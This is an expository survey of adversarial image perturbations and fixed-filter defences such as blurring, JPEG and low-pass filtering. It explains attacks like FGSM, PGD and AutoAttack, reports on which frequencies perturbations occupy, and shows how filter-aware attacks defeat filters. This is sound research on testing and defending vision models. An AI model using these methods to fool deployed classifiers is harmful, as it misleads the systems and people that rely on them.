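# Adversarial image perturbations and the fixed filters used to remove them

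## Adversarial perturbations and what a filter is asked to do

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image that makes a vision model mislabel it, often with high confidence. People usually don't notice the change. One family of defences that needs little computation passes every image through a fixed filter before it reaches the model. The filter may be a blur, JPEG compression, a median filter or another operation that an engineer specifies in advance and that does not learn from data. It is meant to remove the perturbation and keep the picture. Any processing with that aim, whether by a fixed filter or a learned model, is called purification.

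### Origins

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the perturbed images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label randomly picked photographs "ostrich" with changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This average change is less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

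Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations of the same size. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of 0.065 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise more than four times as large caused errors on only 4.3% of the digits. The perturbations computed for this network also caused a smaller network to misclassify about a fifth of the digits.

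It was unclear why such small changes suffice until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model only computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, then adding δ to the image changes the sum by w·δ. When no pixel value may change by more than ε, the sum shifts most if every value moves by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n pixel values and an average weight magnitude of m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of values even though the limit on each stays the same. If the signs of the changes were random instead, most of the contributions would cancel. For weights of similar size, the typical shift would then be smaller by a factor of about √n, which is nearly 400 for a 224 × 224 colour image with its 150,528 values. Deep networks are not linear,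 but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

In the same work, a digit classifier misread 89.4% of the perturbed images. Training it on images with random noise of the same maximum size, as a control, hardly helped (86.2% or 90.4% errors, depending on the noise), whereas training it on adversarial examples cut the errors to 17.9%. Adversarial training is still the main alternative to filtering. Classical denoising filters are designed for noise that is unrelated to anything else, such as film grain. A magnified perturbation can look like grain, but the sign of the change at each pixel depends on the model under attack.

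### Budgets and norms

A perturbation needs a size limit, called the budget ε, because an attacker without one could replace the picture with another. The most common choice caps the change to each pixel value, and the usual cap for small colour images is 8/255. On the scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, a change of at most 3.1% of the brightness range. The attacker may change all the pixels at once, raising some values and lowering others.

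Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures of size in general use:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in L∞ is the per-pixel cap just described.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It stays small when many pixels change very slightly.
- L0 counts the pixels that change at all, however much each one changes.

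Perturbation budgets set in different measures cannot be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74. The usual L2 budget on the same images is much tighter, at 0.5.

Budgets much smaller than 8/255 can be enough to fool a classifier. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a classifier for large photographs, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Newer models are also vulnerable. CLIP labels an image by matching it to text descriptions. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a budget of 1/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy on a set of pet photographs from 87.4% to 1.0%.

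None of these measures tracks human perception well, and real attackers need not stay within bounds defined by them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that threat models based on such bounds are highly limited. But they defend these models as a necessary first step, because a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

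### How attackers compute a perturbation

Most attacks start from the model's loss L, the number that training pushes down and that is high when the model f gives the wrong answer. The attacker pushes it up, within the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Here x is the clean image and y is its correct label. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss.

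The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, once. It moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss, giving the perturbation δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL). For a linear model, this is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget, but for a deep model it is only a rough approximation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in small steps, clipping every pixel back into the allowed range around its original value after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. A typical setting, the default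 in the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026), is 100 steps of 2/255, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 8/255 in total. Attacks often succeed in far fewer steps. In a demonstration in NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a model is given an image of a red traffic light and answers whether to stop or go. After four steps, "stop" still had the higher score, but by the eighth, "go" was well ahead.

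The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that causes a misclassification. It minimises the size of δ plus a penalty, c·f(x + δ). Here f is a function that stays positive until the wrong class has the highest score, and a search over c finds the balance between the two terms. The setting κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin.

A Carlini–Wagner attack with κ set to zero stops just past the point where the label flips, so almost any disturbance of the image may flip it back. A filter that restores the label after such an attack may therefore have removed little of the perturbation. PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, and usually ends much further inside the wrong class.

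PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that when a model is extremely confident, its loss gradient can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks in a fixed suite. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for small perturbations, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models, and in all but two cases they found lower robustness than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum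 test, and it has since become the standard one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and the figure means little without the name of the attack and the budget. It is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed.

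For CIFAR-10, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinary network with no defence at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 93.6% and 75.28% for the most robust model on the list. That model relies on adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended classifier. These figures are useful for judging filters if the attack on the filter is equally strong and equally well informed.

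### What the attacker knows

The defended system passes each image x through a filter g before the model f, so it computes f(g(x)). An attacker can compute the perturbation δ in two ways. A filter-unaware attack raises the loss of the model alone, L(f(x + δ), y), and the defender applies the filter only afterwards, when testing the result. A filter-aware (or adaptive) attack raises the loss of the filter and model together, L(f(g(x + δ)), y).

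An attacker may have the model's architecture, every weight and exact gradients, and still not know that a filter stands in front of it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, call this setting "gray-box". *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) tests it by computing perturbations for the bare Inception v3 network, passing the finished images through JPEG compression or another filter, and feeding them back to the network. Even AutoAttack is a filter-unaware attack when run this way. Some papers describe such tests as "white-box", the usual term for full knowledge, because the attacker knows all of the model. The label does not cover the filter, so a reader has to check which function the attack differentiated.

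Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the filter-unaware setting and call success in it an "absolute bare-minimum". They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should assume the attacker knows the method and lacks only a key. A key has to be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's behaviour. Fixed filters have hardly anything that could serve as one. A defender can change the JPEG quality setting, but it has only about a hundred values, and an attacker can prepare for all of them.

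That position seems right for security claims but perhaps too strict as a rule for research. Perturbations transfer between models, so some attacks will reach a system whose defences the attacker never studied. Filter-unaware tests also show what a filter does to perturbations that were not designed to survive it.

### Two conditions that conflict

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, state the filter's task in two equations. They wrote them for a filter fitted to the spectra of known attacks, but the equations apply to any filter. For every clean image x and every adversarial perturbation δ,

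$$g(x) = x \quad \text{and} \quad g(x+\delta) = x.$$

A filter with both properties could run on every input without detecting which images had been attacked. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an ideal, and no filter can reach it. Each condition is easy to meet alone. A filter that does nothing satisfies the first, and one that turns every image the same flat grey at least makes the clean and attacked versions identical.

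A filter g cannot both leave every clean image unchanged and remove every allowed perturbation if two different clean images, x and x′, differ by no more than the budget. In that case, x′ is also x plus an allowed perturbation, so the first condition requires g(x′) = x′ and the second requires g(x′) = x. If every grid of pixel values counted as a clean image, this conflict would arise for every image. With a budget of 8/255, a sequence of 32 allowed perturbations can turn a black image white.

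So a filter can succeed only by exploiting regularities in clean images, which are not arbitrary grids of numbers, or in the perturbations that attacks produce, which may not be arbitrary either. A defence also doesn't need to recover the clean image exactly. Guo and colleagues ask only that the prediction on the filtered attacked image match the prediction on the clean one, f(g(x + δ)) = f(x). Two photographs of the same still scene may differ by a few brightness levels per pixel, and a filter that returns one in place of the other does no harm, because both should get the same label. The contradiction above rules out perfect restoration, but a filter may still be able to restore the label, depending on how images and perturbations differ.

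### Frequencies, convolution and edges

Most filters rely on a difference in frequency. In an image, frequency means how quickly brightness varies across space. A clear sky that pales slowly towards the horizon has low frequencies, and fine cloth or gravel has high ones. A pattern that alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next has the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold.

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform makes this exact. It rewrites an image of H × W pixels as a sum of H × W waves, each with its own frequency and direction:

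$$X_{k,\ell} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1} x_{h,w}\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{kh}{H}+\frac{\ell w}{W}\right)}$$

The number X at position (k, ℓ) gives the strength and shift of one wave. At k = ℓ = 0 the wave is flat, and X is the sum of all pixel values. An inverse transform recovers the original image exactly. For a colour image, one usually transforms each channel separately, though Kapoor and colleagues transform across the channels as well. The transform is linear, so the spectrum of an attacked image is the spectrum of the clean image plus the spectrum of δ.

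Many filters work on the pixels directly, by convolution. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides over the image, and each output pixel is the weighted sum of the input pixels under it. In the spectrum, convolution multiplies each wave by a fixed factor, though at the image borders this holds only if the image wraps around. A simple blur along one row uses the weights ¼, ½, ¼, and its factor is 1 for a flat region, ½ halfway up the frequency range and 0 at the top.

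The same blur illustrates both of the filter's conditions. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8, the full budget of 8/255, changes a flat grey row with the value 120 into 128, 112, 128, 112. The blur removes the perturbation by returning every value to 120. But it also changes a clean row that crosses the border of an object, turning 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200 into 40, 40, 80, 160, 200, 200. An edge, or sharp step in brightness, is a sum of waves from across the whole frequency range. The high-frequency waves are weaker, but they are needed to keep the edge sharp. A filter that removes high frequencies everywhere therefore softens edges, which carry much of the information that distinguishes one object from another.

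The two conditions are even stricter for filters that are convolutions. Since g(x + δ) = g(x) + g(δ), the filter has to leave every clean image unchanged and send every perturbation to zero, which is possible only if images and perturbations share no frequencies. The blur barely changes a perturbation that adds 8 levels to the left half of a picture and subtracts 8 from the right half, although such a smooth perturbation may or may not fool the model. This argument does not apply to median and guided filters, because they are not convolutions, but the earlier one about neighbouring images still does.

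Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to try such a blur. On handwritten digits, their perturbations raised a convolutional network's error to 100%. A wide Gaussian blur reduced it to 43.8% but raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. With a simpler network, the error on perturbed digits was 43.5% after a narrow blur and 62.8% after the wide one, so stronger filtering was not always better. Gu and Rigazio also recognized that the approach is weak because an attacker can treat the filter and the network as one larger network and compute new perturbations for the pair. When they did this with a learned denoiser in place of the blur, the new perturbations were smaller than the ones that had fooled the network alone.

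They concluded from the partial success of the blur that adversarial noise lies mostly at high frequencies. The experiment supports this only weakly, because their attack looked for small perturbations, which nearly any disturbance may undo. Adding random noise to the input and the inner layers of the convolutional network removes no frequencies from the image, yet it also corrected the classification of more than 35% of the attacked digits.

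## Which image frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy

Gu and Rigazio inferred that adversarial noise lies mostly at high frequencies. This became the usual argument for spectral filters, which keep, weaken or remove parts of an image according to their frequency. The argument assumes that image content lies at low frequencies and perturbations at high ones. The assumption about images is roughly right, at least for energy, which falls steeply as frequency rises because photographs consist largely of broad areas and gentle shading. The frequencies that perturbations occupy depend on the model, the data and the method of measurement.

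### Measuring a perturbation's spectrum

Researchers usually attack a few thousand test images, mostly with PGD, and subtract each clean image from its attacked version to get the perturbation δ. They take the Fourier transform of each δ to find its strength at each frequency, then average these strengths over all the images. The resulting map is usually drawn with the lowest frequencies at the centre. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged only over images on which the attack had succeeded.

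These maps are easy to misread, because most of the waves in a two-dimensional spectrum have fairly high frequencies. In a 224 × 224 image, only 10% of the waves repeat 40 times or fewer across the picture. Random noise with equal strength at every frequency therefore still has 90% of its energy in waves that repeat more than 40 times.

Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" only relative to the spectrum of natural images. A perturbation with equal power at every frequency counts as high-frequency in this sense, because it is strong compared with the image at high frequencies and negligible at low ones.

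Some recent claims may reflect little more than this. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that the damage attacks do to both the amplitude (strength) and phase (position) of an image's waves grows almost steadily with frequency. A flat perturbation would be enough to produce the phase curve, since the same added wave shifts a weak wave further than a strong one. *MANI-Pure* (2025) also finds perturbations concentrated in high-frequency bands, using a radial spectrum, which groups the waves into rings around the centre. The outer rings contain more waves, so the result depends on whether one adds up the energy in each ring or averages it.

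### Energy and harm

A perturbation can have energy at a frequency without doing any harm there. For a small δ, the change in the loss is roughly ∇ₓL·δ, a weighted sum like the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. The same sum can run over frequencies instead of pixels:

$$\nabla_x L\cdot\delta=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k,\ell}\overline{G_{k,\ell}}\,D_{k,\ell}$$

G and D are the Fourier transforms of the gradient and of δ, and the bar marks the complex conjugate. Each wave's contribution depends on its strength in δ, the model's sensitivity to that frequency, and how closely the phases of G and D match there, so even a strong wave adds nothing if the model is insensitive to it.

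Attacks with a per-pixel budget, such as FGSM and PGD, add some energy at frequencies that barely affect the loss, because they use only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the gradient along a row of pixels is a smooth wave. Its sign is a square wave that jumps between +1 and −1, and about 19% of a square wave's energy lies at higher frequencies than the original wave. To a first approximation, that 19% does not change the loss. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) noticed this effect in their own attacks. Their L2 attack doesn't take the sign, so it doesn't add this energy.

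Measuring harm takes a separate experiment, and there are several designs. Yin and colleagues add a single wave of fixed strength to the images, record the error rate, and repeat for every frequency to get what they call a Fourier heat map. Maiya and colleagues run attacks restricted to chosen frequencies. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) compute an ordinary perturbation, filter it, and add what is left to the clean image.

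I would trust the heat map least as a guide to attacks.

The waves added to CIFAR-10 images have an L2 norm of 4, more than twice the maximum of 1.74 under a budget of 8/255 per pixel value. Their sign is random, whereas an attacker would fit the waves to the image.

### Early findings: flat spectra and grids

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations spread evenly over all frequencies when the network was trained ordinarily. When it was adversarially trained, the perturbations had a spectrum like that of natural images, strongest at low frequencies.

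Their heat maps showed that the ordinary network was highly sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies, so removing the high frequencies still leaves an attacker many others to use. They concluded that JPEG compression, or any other method that works by removing high-frequency content, should not be robust to worst-case perturbations.

Yin and colleagues also found that high frequencies, which hold little of an image's energy, carry a good deal of information that a model can use. They trained and tested classifiers on heavily filtered versions of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was above 30% on images that kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour. It reached 50% on images that kept only high frequencies, although the remaining detail was nearly invisible to people.

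Kapoor and colleagues found a much more distinctive spectrum in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They attacked two networks, ICNet and FCN, on German street scenes of 2048 × 1024 pixels and averaged the spectra over 2,975 images. The perturbations for ICNet showed a grid of peaks that clean images lacked, while those for FCN showed a box-shaped pattern. The ICNet grid hardly changed with the image, the budget (5 to 20 brightness levels) or the number of attack steps (10 to 50), and it appeared under four kinds of attack with different aims.

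Kapoor and colleagues trace the grid to the layers that resize images inside the network. ICNet resizes by interpolation in six places, and the gradient passes back through them to reach the pixels. In a test on one network with one attack, changing the interpolation method changed the pattern, and more advanced methods weakened it.

A simple case shows how resizing can leave such a mark. If a layer keeps only every second pixel in a row, only those pixels receive any gradient, so the attack adds, say, ε to each of them and leaves the rest alone. This is a constant shift of ε/2 plus an alternation of ±ε/2, which has the highest possible frequency and holds half of the perturbation's energy. The network, however, receives only a uniformly brighter row. A low-pass filter would remove the alternation but leave the shift of ε/2.

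### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy depend on the dataset, and are not always high or always low. They studied ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images. They split the gradients used to compute the attack into 64 frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that is also part of JPEG. For ordinary CIFAR-10 models, these gradients were strongest towards the high frequencies. For the other two datasets, they were strongest at low to middle frequencies.

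The pattern persisted with a second convolutional network (VGG-16), with smaller versions of the images and with L2 attacks. However, the maps use histogram equalisation, which stretches small differences over the full range of shades, so they show where the gradient is stronger but not by how much.

When Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the content in the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The models trained on larger images therefore relied far more on low frequencies.

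Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by filtering the perturbations themselves. The high-frequency part of a perturbation did more harm than the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images (32 × 32) but fall into 100 classes instead of ten, so resolution can't be the whole explanation for the difference.

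### Convolutional networks and transformers

These dataset comparisons all used convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared the two families on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025). They computed perturbations with FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, then passed clean and attacked images through a low-pass filter, gradually raising its cutoff frequency.

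Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were almost equally accurate on clean and attacked images when only the lowest frequencies remained. As the filter let higher frequencies through, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero. For the transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B), accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies, and accuracy on attacked images began to fall at a lower cutoff. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on transformers work through low and middle ones.

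At low frequencies, a small accuracy gap doesn't show that the perturbation is harmless, because a classifier that is nearly guessing has little accuracy to lose. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored only 17.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images reduced to their lowest 8 × 8 frequencies, where guessing would give 10%. Chen and colleagues also ran a better test that keeps the picture complete, combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one, and vice versa. It confirmed the role of middle and high frequencies for an ordinary ResNet-18, but they did not report it for transformers.

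Input size may also matter. ViT-B/16 cuts its input into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a CIFAR image at its original size would give only four patches. Users normally enlarge such images first, often to 224 × 224, which puts all the original detail in the lowest seventh of the frequency range in each direction. Chen and colleagues don't give the input size for their transformers. If they enlarged the images before the attack, some of the detail that counts as low-frequency for a transformer would count as high-frequency for a convolutional network.

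In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) computed the spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations. An ordinary ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 relied less on high frequencies than their ordinary CIFAR-10 model. It also relied more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet models they compared, an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 and a classifier built on a diffusion model's features. This is some independent support for the transformer result, but the dataset and resolution also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

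### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes a model rely more on low frequencies, most visibly on CIFAR-10. When Huang and colleagues kept only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies in clean CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 dropped from 94.4% to 46.7%, while that of an adversarially trained one dropped only from 82.0% to 78.6%. Perturbations computed against the adversarially trained model also moved to lower frequencies. Relying on low frequencies can reduce accuracy when those frequencies are altered. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training reduced accuracy on images with artificial fog, a mostly low-frequency change, from 90.0% to 72.6%.

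*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift inside CLIP. The paper compares the original model with FARE, a version fine-tuned on adversarial images. CLIP's first layer multiplies each patch of the image by a set of learned kernels. Nie and colleagues took the Fourier transform of these kernels in both models and calculated the difference in strength at each frequency. FARE's kernels were stronger at low frequencies and mostly unchanged or weaker at high ones, so its first layer acts partly as a low-pass filter.

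They then moved FARE's layers into the original CLIP one after another. The first layer alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0% on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. Adding the attention module of the first block, the part that exchanges information between patches, raised it to 80.7%. These gains are weaker evidence of robustness if AutoAttack didn't generate new perturbations for each hybrid model. The swap also transfers everything else that fine-tuning changed in the layer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of low-pass filtering.

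Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that low-pass behaviour is not enough to make a model robust. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. Its accuracy was 92.0% on clean, unfiltered images but only 0.05% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The perturbations had shifted into the band of frequencies that the model had learned to use.

### Why the findings disagree

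Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, place CLIP's main weakness at middle and high frequencies. This seems to contradict the result for transformers, since the CLIP models they tested are transformers. Part of the disagreement arises because the papers use "low" differently. A pattern that repeats every four pixels falls in the lower half of Maiya and colleagues' 64 frequencies, but it repeats 56 times across a 224-pixel image, well outside the range of 0 to 30 that *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* gives as an example of low frequencies. The two findings also overlap, because both include the middle of the spectrum.

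The size of the effect in CLIP is also uncertain. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that 89% to 90% of the gradient's energy lies at middle and high frequencies for three CLIP models, and 94.8% for a version that takes 336-pixel images. If the boundary is a radius of 40, the default for the paper's filter, energy spread evenly across all frequencies would give 90.0% and 95.5% respectively, so the reported figures would show no preference for high frequencies. The paper also finds that attacks confined to low frequencies need much larger perturbations, which is better evidence, although the low band also gives the attacker far fewer frequency components to work with.

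The dataset probably explains more of the disagreement than the architecture does, because results on CIFAR-10 differ from those on other datasets even when the network stays the same. A difference between convolutional networks and transformers is plausible, but none of these studies has cleanly separated it from the effect of input size.

Most perturbations against ordinary models are high-frequency only in the sense that they have more high-frequency energy than natural images do, which a low-pass filter can remove. The claim that this high-frequency content causes the model's errors fits ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 best and does not hold for adversarially trained models. A measured spectrum describes one kind of attack on one model, and perturbations can shift to other frequencies once the model stops using the high ones.

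## Spectral filters: Fourier, JPEG, wavelet and Wiener

Spectral filters differ in the patterns they split an image into. A Fourier filter uses waves that span the whole image, JPEG uses cosine patterns inside blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and a wavelet filter uses short patterns of several sizes. Some filters remove everything above a chosen frequency, while others also depend on how strong each pattern is or what a known attack looks like.

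### Low-pass filters

A low-pass filter takes the Fourier transform of an image, multiplies each wave by a factor between 0 and 1, and transforms the result back:

$$g(x)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

The mask M holds one factor for each wave, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the ideal low-pass filter, the factor depends only on whether the wave's frequency ρ, in cycles per image, exceeds a cutoff r:

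$$M(\rho)=\begin{cases}1 & \rho\le r\\ 0 & \rho>r\end{cases}$$

The waves inside the circle of radius r form the pass band. The highest frequency along a row or column is half its number of pixels, or 112 for a 224 × 224 image.

Suppose the cutoff is half of that, 56, which *Frequency Composition for Compressed and Domain-Adaptive Neural Networks* (2025) also uses to train networks on low-frequency photographs. The circle covers π·56² of the 224² waves, which is π/16, or about 20%. If a perturbation has equal energy at every frequency, the filter keeps about 20% of its energy. L2 length is the square root of energy, so the perturbation's length falls to about 44% of its original value.

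A typical photograph keeps much more of its energy, about 85% excluding the mean brightness, which the filter does not change. The photograph's power falls roughly as 1/ρ², and a ring of radius ρ contains about 2πρ waves, so the energy in each ring is roughly proportional to 1/ρ. The total energy in rings 1 to r is therefore roughly proportional to ln r, and the fraction kept is about ln 56/ln 112.

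A perturbation that lies entirely inside the pass band keeps 100% of its energy. The 20% figure is for an attack that spreads its energy evenly, which an attacker doesn't have to do.

Losing 15% of the photograph's energy is also a large change to the image. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, the loss changes them by about 23 levels (root mean square), nearly three times the largest change allowed by a budget of 8/255. A classifier can often tolerate this change because it wasn't chosen to raise the classifier's loss.

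The sharp cutoff also causes ringing, a series of ripples beside every edge. In a long row of pixels that steps from 40 to 200, a cutoff at half the highest frequency changes the values around the edge from 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200 to 29, 29, 80, 160, 211, 211. The ripples reach 11 levels, more than the 8 that the attacker may use. The simple blur described earlier softens this edge by the same amount but adds no ripples.

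A Gaussian low-pass filter avoids ringing by lowering the factors gradually:

$$M(\rho)=e^{-\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

A Gaussian low-pass filter is equivalent to convolution with a bell-shaped kernel whose weights are all positive, so the output can't overshoot an edge. With σ = 56 in the same 224 × 224 image, the kernel has a standard deviation of only 0.64 pixels. Like the ideal filter, it keeps about a fifth of an evenly spread perturbation's energy, but it keeps 79% of the photograph's energy instead of 85% because it weakens many waves that the ideal filter leaves unchanged.

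Other masks fall between the two. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026), which studies a privacy attack, uses the factor 1/(1 + (ρ/r)²ⁿ). A larger n gives a sharper cutoff and more ringing. Like the other masks here, this one changes only the strength of each wave, not its position, so it can't shift the image.

Dang and Matsui (2020), in *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, concluded that Gaussian blurring works only against small perturbations. They computed their attack with a repeated form of FGSM against Inception v3 without the filter. They tested only a handful of their own photographs, so the evidence is weak.

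### JPEG compression

JPEG's designers wanted to save storage by discarding detail that people barely notice. The method first separates brightness from colour and shrinks the two colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block p:

$$C_{u,v}=\tfrac14\,a_u a_v\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7}p_{i,j}\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16}$$

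Here a₀ is 1/√2 and every other a is 1. The 64 coefficients C give the strengths of 64 patterns, from a uniform block to a fine checkerboard. The next stage, quantisation, rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size q:

$$\hat C_{u,v}=q_{u,v}\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C_{u,v}}{q_{u,v}}\right)$$

The steps are larger for finer patterns. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the step is 16 for the block's average and 99 for the finest pattern. At quality 25, both steps are twice as large. A decoder reverses the cosine transform to recover the pixels.

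Because JPEG rounds coefficients, it can remove one perturbation and amplify a slightly stronger one. At quality 50, it removes a checkerboard perturbation that alternates between +7 and −7 on a flat grey block with the value 120, because all of the perturbation's coefficients round to zero. With +8 and −8, the coefficient of the finest pattern is 52.6, just over half its step of 99, so it rounds up to 99. The pixels in the middle of the decoded block then differ from 120 by about 24 levels, three times the original perturbation. At quality 25, JPEG removes both perturbations.

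JPEG is more likely to preserve coarse perturbations. Raising every pixel in the block by 8 levels changes the coefficient for the block's average by 64, which is exactly four quantization steps at quality 50, so JPEG keeps the whole change.

Strong JPEG compression also introduces block artefacts. JPEG rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks may no longer match at their borders and a grid becomes visible. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, point out that such artefacts can make an image unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

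The quality setting therefore matters a lot. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, using Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The attack was ten steps of iterated FGSM at 8/255 and did not take the filter into account. Without a filter, it reduced a ResNet50 to 4.0% accuracy and a ViT-B/16 to 0.6%.

| JPEG quality | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, attacked | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, attacked |
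|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.8% | 15.3% | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| 75 | 99.7% | 82.4% | 99.9% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 96.3% | 99.9% | 15.9% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 91.1% |

The transformer needed much stronger compression than the convolutional network. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that attacks on transformers work through lower frequencies, which JPEG rounds less coarsely. Here both models classified the same photographs, so a difference in dataset can't explain the gap. But the study did not measure the perturbations' spectra, and the transformer was also somewhat weaker without any filter.

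Filtering appears to reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly when the test uses ten easy classes. The loss is larger on the full ImageNet validation set, where a ResNet50 scores about 80% without a filter and *Keep It Real* reports 70.3% on clean images after JPEG. Accuracy was 60.8% under filter-unaware PGD at 8/255, and the strongest filter-aware attack reduced it to 0.2%.

JPEG can also weaken some attacks that don't limit how much each pixel changes. Adversarial patches are one such attack, confined to one area of a scene. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) argues, however, that filters aimed at high frequencies are unlikely to remove patches, because patches contain large blocks of colour.

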